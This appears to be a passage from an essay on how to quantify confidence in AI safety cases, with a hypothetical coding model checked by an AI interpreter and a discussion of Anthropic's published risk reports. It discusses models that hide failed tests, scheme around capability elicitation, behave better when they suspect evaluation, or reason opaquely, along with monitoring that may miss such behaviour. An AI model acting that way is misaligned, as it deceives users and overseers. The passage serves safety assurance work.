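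*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss. Nine judges from seven families of models assessed how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and together they provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of votes among *n* judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges amount to 2.2 if ρ is about 0.39. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

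These studies tested judgments about text, not activations, so their correlations don't carry over directly to an AI interpreter. None of them supports the 5% in the example. To estimate the overlap for the coding model, engineers could give both AI systems the same planted faults and count how often both miss the same one. They can also avoid some AI judgments by using ordinary software to check whether a test failed and whether the model deleted it. Only the wording of the closing message then needs judgment, and people can read a sample of those messages.

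### Dependencies that need a Bayesian network

Reviewers can allow for one shared fault by hand, but this becomes difficult when several faults overlap. For the coding model, a bias in the interpreter would affect the labels, the search and the grading. A text sample that contained no failed tests would affect the labels and the replacement model but not the grading. Activations from the wrong version of the model would spoil all the internal evidence but would not affect the behavioural tests.

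A Bayesian belief network, like the one for the fallible test oracle, can represent these connections. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the simpler formulas by default and a network when a step's subclaims have complex dependencies. Drawing the network usually shows whether the dependencies are complex enough to need it.

A network also lets evidence about one part of the argument change confidence in another. Suppose that people regrade some of the coding model's closing messages and find that the AI made the same mistake repeatedly. Assume that this would happen with a probability of 0.8 if the AI were systematically wrong, and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a systematic fault then rises from 5% to

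(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30

Confidence from the internal evidence falls from 0.723 to 0.70 × 0.761 = 0.54, even though nobody has examined any more labels or graphs. If reviewers had only the formulas, they would have to notice this connection themselves.

The disadvantage of a network is that it needs a lot of input. A yes-or-no fact with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to guess many of them. Software cannot derive the network's structure from the argument either, because the argument does not show how subclaims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise an automatic method that turns each link from a subclaim to its parent into an arrow. The resulting network has no arrows between subclaims, so it leaves out the dependencies that would justify building a network.

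They prefer a third option, developing a separate theory of how two particular kinds of evidence work together. For instance, one might show that a testing method catches some classes of fault and that static analysis catches others. For an AI interpreter, the equivalent would be a record of which kinds of concealment each method finds in planted-mechanism tests. If searching the features finds almost every mechanism that works through features, and exchanging attention patterns between runs finds most of those that work through attention, the developer has a reason to combine the two methods without guessing whether they are independent.

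### Keeping ignorance apart from disbelief

A probability of 0.5 can mean that nobody has investigated a claim, or that people have investigated it thoroughly and found equal evidence on both sides. Two related theories distinguish between these situations, which their supporters regard as a reason to use them in assurance cases.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave part of their belief uncommitted. For the claim that the coding model has no concealment mechanism, a reviewer might assign 0.6 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.3 to "could be either". The belief in the claim is 0.6, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. The 0.3 difference between belief and plausibility represents the reviewer's ignorance.

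Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. If *b*, *d* and *u* are the amounts assigned to true, false and either, the combined belief is

*b* = (*b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁*d*₂ − *d*₁*b*₂)

The numerator covers the combinations in which at least one source supports the claim and the other does not contradict it. Dividing by the denominator excludes the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. When neither source assigns anything to "false", the rule reduces to 1 − *u*₁*u*₂, or one minus the product of the doubts. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) sets disbelief to zero and treats whatever is not confidence as uncertainty. For the internal and behavioural evidence, Dempster's rule would then also give 0.952, and that figure would be wrong for the same reason if one AI had graded both.

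The rescaling has caused the most controversy. An example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows why. Adapted to this setting, it involves two AI interpreters that disagree about how a model hides failures. The first assigns a belief of 0.99 to deleting tests and 0.01 to omitting failures. The second assigns 0.99 to false passes and 0.01 to omitting failures. The only consistent combination is that the model omits failures, so the rule discards the rest and rescales the belief in omission to 1, although both interpreters thought it very unlikely. Researchers have since proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the existence of so many as a sign that the question is not settled.

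Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also uses belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It adds a base rate *a*, the probability one would assign with no evidence. An assessor can calculate such an "opinion" from *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it:

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The expected probability is *b* + *a* × *u*. The table applies this formula to the claim that the interpreter will find the next planted mechanism, using a base rate of 0.5 and invented records from planted-mechanism tests.

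| Planted mechanisms found | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 160 of 200 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The interpreter finds 80% of the mechanisms in each of the last three rows, but a reader can see at once how much testing each figure is based on.

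In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that subjective logic does not replace probability theory. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate. They see the advantage of subjective logic as keeping uncertainty visible at every claim and providing standard operations for combining opinions. In their example, a detector for traffic cones found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then raised this by hand because they did not know enough about the quality of the test data. A developer would have to do the same with a long record of planted mechanisms, because counting successes cannot show whether natural mechanisms are harder to find.

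Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend this to a complete argument in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign opinions to the links between claims as well as to the evidence, with a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for each link. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim reached a belief of only 0.86, and the other 0.14 was uncertainty from the links. With more realistic evidence, the result was 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty, which shows that most of the missing confidence came from a lack of evidence rather than from evidence against the claim. One branch had no evidence, but this counted as uncertainty rather than disbelief, so it did not weaken the better-supported branch beside it.

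Supporters of Dempster–Shafer theory also have a practical reason for using it. *Support for argument structures review and assessment* argues that Bayesian networks demand much expertise and input before they produce any conclusion, whereas its own Dempster–Shafer method asks assessors to choose from simple scales. The weakness is in converting these choices into numbers, which *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions* concedes are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) therefore offers a purely qualitative alternative alongside its numerical method. The calculation can also cause problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes researchers who found that their Dempster–Shafer method amplified or weakened confidence because it multiplied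 fractions at each step.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept these theories as plausible for weighing evidence against a claim, but not for the reasoning above it. They argue that the theories combine three tasks: checking whether the argument is sound, dealing with objections, and measuring the argument's strength. In Assurance 2.0, people first resolve the defeaters and confirm that the argument is logically sound, and only then assign numbers. By then, the case should contain no unresolved evidence against its claims.

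The objection to subjective logic is right about disbelief. If another team reports a component that hides failed tests, the engineers should investigate it rather than enter it as 0.1 of disbelief that favourable evidence can outweigh. The objection is weaker for ignorance, which remains after people have resolved every known defeater. A reviewer still needs to know whether a confidence of 0.80 comes from five tests or 200. Subjective logic represents this difference directly, but a developer who prefers ordinary probability can report the number of tests and a confidence interval instead.

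Neither theory removes the problem of a common cause. When an argument needs several claims, subjective logic multiplies the expected probabilities of independent opinions just as ordinary probability does, so 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 again give 0.612. Herd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their operations for combining claims and accumulating evidence assume independence, and that real cases often violate this assumption, for example when several measurements rely on the same AI model. Subjective logic has an averaging operation for dependent evidence, but the assessor has to know that the evidence is dependent before choosing that operation.

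## Accepting residual doubts, and whether confidence should be a number

Under Assurance 2.0, a single open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. Applied strictly, this rule would block any release of the coding model, because engineers can't test every feature label or exclude every backup route. Developers therefore accept some defeaters as residual doubts. Someone must then judge whether the remaining confidence is enough for release, and people disagree about whether expressing it as a number helps.

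### When a doubt may stay open

Bloomfield and Rushby let a developer accept a doubt only if its risk is below a threshold. The risk depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong in accepting the doubt and on the worst harm that could follow. They usually judge the risk in words, using four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | The search may be unable to find concealment that works through attention | Remove or reduce the doubt before release |
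| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it | A feature that the interpreter dismissed may have a wrong label | Count these doubts and limit their number |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | A few hundred dismissed features remain after engineers have cleared the rest by other means | Accept the group and record its size |
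| Negligible | Even many such doubts together stay below the threshold | Some labels contain spelling mistakes that do not change their meaning | Accept them |

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain in a finished case. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a minor doubt is a question that static analysis could not settle and a person had to review. Ten such doubts might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

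Label doubts add up in the same way. Suppose that the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that a dismissed feature belongs to a concealment mechanism. The interpreter dismissed 6,000 features because of their labels, and engineers estimate the chance that any one dismissal was a mistake of this kind at 1 in 100,000. Each doubt is a thousand times below the limit, but together they come to

6,000 × 0.00001 = 0.06

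or 6%, which is six times the limit. Suppose that ordinary software then shows that 5,500 of these features were never active in any of the 400 runs with a failed test. An inactive feature adds nothing to the model's output, so those 5,500 cannot have driven concealment in these runs. The other 500 carry a total chance of 0.5%, and the developer can class them as manageable.

The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is a judgment. If a blind review showed that the labelling model regularly mislabelled evasive summaries as ordinary, engineers might raise the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The same 500 doubts would then total 5%, which would no longer be manageable.

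Some doubts don't fit into any class because nobody can estimate their risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found one when it applied the method to an argument that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. The developer planned to watch for new kinds of attack after release, but might not notice them in time. Accepting that doubt would require estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The coding model's developer has the same difficulty with the doubt that the model hides failures in a way nobody has thought of. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, meaning measures that limit harm whatever its source.

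Being below the threshold may also not be enough. Feakins and colleagues explain that established safety practice names a risk owner, who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation expects the owner to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. Suppressing each of the 500 features separately in all 400 runs would take 200,000 runs. If this needed only a few days of computing, the developer should do it, even though the doubts are already manageable.

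### How confidence enters the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby combine confidence and risk in one formula:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here P(ok) is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if the argument gives no support.

Suppose that "risk" means the chance that an unreported test failure causes serious harm in the coding model's first year of use. The risk is 0.001 if the argument is correct, since even an honest model can overlook a failure, and 0.05 if the argument is not. With the confidence of 0.761 that reviewers reached by the conditional chain, the total is

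0.761 × 0.001 + 0.239 × 0.05 = 0.0127

About 94% of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the formula for combining doubts matters a great deal. From the same three estimates, reviewers could calculate a confidence as low as 0.55, which gives a risk of 0.0231, or as high as 0.997, which gives a risk of 0.0011.

If a wrong label has spoiled the search, R(not ok) is the risk of releasing a similar model that nobody has searched. The model may still be honest, so a reviewer who enters the risk from a model that conceals failures will overstate the total.

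The formula also shows where further work would help most:

| Change | P(ok) | R(ok) | R(not ok) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0127 |
| Make an honest model half as likely to overlook failures | 0.761 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0123 |
| Improve the argument | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| Halve the risk if the argument is wrong | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.0067 |
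| Cut that risk by nine-tenths | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0020 |

The last change may be the easiest. Ordinary software could show users the test results directly and flag any test that the model deleted or edited. Users would then learn of most failures whatever the model wrote. The developer would need a confidence of about 0.98 to reach a total of 0.0020 through the argument alone.

This supports the main criticism Feakins and colleagues make in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue, shortly before release, that testers found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. They want safety cases to cover decisions from before training until the system's retirement. An interpreter's search that finds nothing is the kind of late evidence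 they criticise. The developer of the coding model could add earlier evidence, for example that training never rewarded cheerful summaries of failed runs.

Such evidence cannot replace the search, because developers do not specify what a model learns the way engineers specify an engine. But it gives reviewers reason to be more confident before the search begins, and safeguards in the product reduce the harm if the search missed something.

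The formula gives little guidance for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there is even a tiny chance of human extinction, the severity seems infinite. R(not ok) would then outweigh everything else at any confidence below 1, and the developer would have to argue about what further precautions are reasonable.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby recall two decisions that show the dangers of stating confidence in either words or numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

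Graydon and Holloway (2016) give the most thorough criticism of numerical confidence in assurance cases in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report followed by a journal paper in 2017. They examined twelve techniques: five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals included a single worked example with a plausible result, which Graydon and Holloway argue is not enough to show that a technique is trustworthy. Since one bad example can cast doubt on a technique, they reproduced the published examples where they could and changed the inputs. They got implausible results from nine of the twelve techniques.

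In one type of counterexample, a very weak subclaim barely lowers the overall confidence because the others are strong. Bloomfield and Rushby restate it as an argument with twenty subclaims, nineteen strong and one very weak. If the strong subclaims each have a confidence of 0.95 and the weak one has 0.05, the average is still 0.905. In the coding model's case, the weak subclaim could be that the search can find concealment that works through attention.

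Another counterexample is a small argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated the hazards on a list. When confidence that the list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.01%, the technique's calculated confidence in safety falls only from 89.996% to 86.404%. This is absurd, because eliminating the listed hazards proves little if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

The result can also depend on how the writer divides the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average confidence of 72.5%. If the writer splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

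### Whether the reply succeeds

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method avoids all three problems. Reviewers calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and they would never accept a subclaim with a confidence of 0.05 as true. For the hazard list, the method multiplies by the confidence in the sideclaim, so the result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. They consider the split into ten contrived because an argument's natural divisions leave little room for such choices, and because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

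The answer about the weak subclaim works for extreme values but not for middling ones. Suppose nineteen subclaims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.70. Reviewers might well judge all of them true. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the check for soundness does not reveal such differences, and they see this as a reason to use numbers. But the average, 0.976, hides the weak subclaim too. The product is more sensitive: it is 0.58 here and would be 0.82 if every subclaim had 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product as a warning signal. A developer should therefore report the lowest estimate beside the total.

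For the hazard list, the corrected method gives 0.009%, which overcorrects if it is read as the probability that the system is safe. Hafver and colleagues' formula, which allows for ignorance when a sideclaim fails, puts that probability at almost exactly 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby's 0.009% makes sense only as confidence in the argument, which is the input the risk formula requires.

Weighting each part by its share of the risk solves the problem of splitting more simply than their solution does, because splitting a part also splits its weight. Two parts that each carry half of the risk give 72.5%, and dividing one of them into ten doesn't change the result.

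Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection is that almost nobody had checked whether calculated confidence is right. They found only two studies that tried:

- In an experiment with 31 master's students, a technique's results differed from the students' own judgments by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on a five-point scale. The students differed from their own earlier answers by about as much. However, the researchers used the same data to set up the technique and to test it, and the students may have been wrong.
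- In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral. This shows what the experts expected, but not whether they were right.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they hope their method will prove valuable, but they offer no such test of it. Developers could run one for an AI interpreter. In a planted-mechanism test, the engineers know which models conceal failures, so reviewers could state their confidence in each of the interpreter's findings before seeing the answers. If about 80% of the findings they rated at 0.8 confidence proved true, their estimates would deserve some trust, at least for planted mechanisms.

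### Letting language models estimate the numbers

Every formula for confidence needs initial estimates, and some of these are forecasts of how people will behave. The argument about cyberattacks, for example, includes the claim that the company would take its AI system offline within a day if the safety case failed. Someone has to estimate how likely executives are to follow that rule when it costs them money. Each estimate in this argument needed to be about 0.993, which is hard to defend for a forecast of what executives will do.

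*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the Delphi method to try to make such estimates more reproducible. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The paper replaces the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy is prompted to take one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and gives a probability. The process stops when the standard deviation of the answers falls below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure is an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed little.

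The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended, and the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters of the cyberattack argument was to be true. Seven of the answers were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the defeater that a model might scheme and so get around the fine-tuning that testers use to reveal its abilities. Over ten repetitions, the answers had standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

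This consistency shows only that the procedure gives similar answers each time, though the researchers count it as a strength. Fifty copies of one model have the same training whatever role the prompt gives them, so they are likely to share its errors. The success on Metaculus may not carry over to defeaters, because the Metaculus questions had definite answers. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", one of the eight defeaters, is too vague for anyone to check later whether 71% was a good estimate. For the coding model, if a language model also estimated how likely the AI interpreter was to be wrong, one fault could affect both the finding and the confidence in it.

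A developer can sometimes avoid such estimates by making a more modest claim based on counting. Suppose the coding model honestly reported the failure in all 400 runs where a test failed. The developer could then claim, at 95% statistical confidence, that the model hides fewer than 0.75% of failures in runs of this kind. The claim allows for some concealment and covers only similar runs, but a reviewer can check the calculation.

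### Which doubts to investigate first

The same paper uses its estimates to rank defeaters. Developers should start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, then turn to those that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system. A score puts the rest in order:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

The probability is the chance that the defeater is true, the impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if engineers refuted it, and the effort is a rating between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the weights *w*. With all weights set to 1, the doubt that new attacks could go unnoticed for weeks scores

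(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

and the doubt that managers would ignore the shutdown rule scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer would investigate the unnoticed attacks first.

Because the score adds probability and impact, a likely but trivial doubt can outrank an unlikely but serious one. In the coding model's case, suppose there is a 0.8 probability that some labels for rare features are vague, with an impact of 0.01, and a 0.1 probability that the activations came from an old version of the model, with an impact of 0.3. If each takes an effort of 0.4, the vague labels score 2.0 and the old version scores 1.0. Multiplying probability by impact gives 0.008 for the labels and 0.03 for the old version, which reverses the order. This is closer to the usual test of whether a check is worth the effort, and better suited to an argument that one serious fault could overturn. The paper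 notes that the choice of weights can change the ranking and advises developers to test this.

### Deciding without a number

Hafver and colleagues, who prefer not to calculate probabilities, treat a claim as true or false only if the knowledge supporting it is strong, which requires four conditions:

- **Direction:** there is enough evidence, it consistently points one way, and people have looked for evidence against the claim.
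- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is not in dispute.
- **Source:** the source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified the evidence.
- **Method:** experts recognise the method and people applied it correctly, or independent experts have examined a new method and found it suitable.

Otherwise the claim is uncertain, and the uncertainty normally spreads to the top claim. An AI interpreter's search would often fail on interpretation and method, because researchers still disagree so much about what features and graphs show. The developer could still treat a claim as an assumption if there were a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect that it had become false and respond. Software that shows users the test results directly could serve this purpose.

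These conditions make it hard to use a calculation to hide ignorance. However, a case with one doubtful label and a case with no search would both count as uncertain. A manager who must choose between them still needs a way to compare the sizes of the doubts, such as the four classes of residual doubt.

Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to put in writing what they themselves do not understand. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker argues that they understand the safety argument, the system, the decision and the choice of alternatives well enough to decide. A register lists the gaps. For each item the decision-maker answers two questions: how well do I grasp this, and does my decision depend on grasping it? For the coding model, a manager's register might include these entries:

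| Item | Manager's grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engineers train a sparse autoencoder | Its role only | No, only on how well the features do in tests | Record the gap |
| Why the interpreter left 20 runs untraced | None | Yes | Find out before deciding |
| What the graphs leave out about attention | Partial | Yes | Rely on a named specialist and explain why, or approve only a narrower claim |

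A gap in the manager's understanding is harmless unless it affects the decision, in which case it is a defeater of the manager's claim to understand enough. If the manager can neither close the gap nor justify relying on someone else, Barrett and colleagues regard it as a reason not to decide. They also treat a feeling of unease as a reason to look for a specific fault, and record it as a defeater if the unease remains after they investigate.

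The register's weakness is that people who don't understand something may also misjudge whether it matters. A manager who had never heard of attention patterns, for example, would not list them. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose tests, such as defending the case without AI help or finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. They have tried the method in a role-play set in a fictional robotics company, where it led them to change the decision and the safety case as they worked. They have not yet given the tests to anyone.

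### What Anthropic's own documents show

Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 show how a developer handles interpretability evidence in practice. Researchers found things inside the models such as unspoken beliefs about being evaluated or an awareness of breaking the rules. Findings like these can reduce confidence in other evidence.

Anthropic in effect accepted a residual doubt when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It estimated from the model's internals that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which undercuts the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. Anthropic judged the rate low enough, together with other evidence, to keep its confidence in the conclusions. Whether the doubt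 is acceptable depends less on how often the model suspects a test than on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, which engineers can investigate by suppressing the features involved.

The documents also state some limits of their evidence. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has an appendix on the basis for trusting its automated evaluation and monitoring tools, which resembles a separate confidence argument. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader of the original version could easily have missed the difference between what was tested and the broader, more useful claim about the whole system.

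A doubt accepted for one model may not be acceptable for the next. The Opus 4.6 report and Anthropic's first general risk report, from February 2026, both include an appendix on their models' limited ability to reason opaquely (without showing the reasoning). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Any doubt that Anthropic had classed as minor because hidden reasoning was weak would need a new assessment.

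Anthropic states its overall judgment of alignment risk in words. In June 2026, it corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had given this risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

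The risk formula shows why greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating. With the invented risks for the coding model, a fall in confidence from 0.98 to 0.90 raises the total from 0.0020 to 0.0059, even though neither risk has changed. A numerical range beside each rating would let readers see whether a change from "very low" to "low" was that large or much smaller.

Numbers would not have answered an outside reviewer's objections, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February report, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, but METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had published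 its argument and evidence as well as the final rating.
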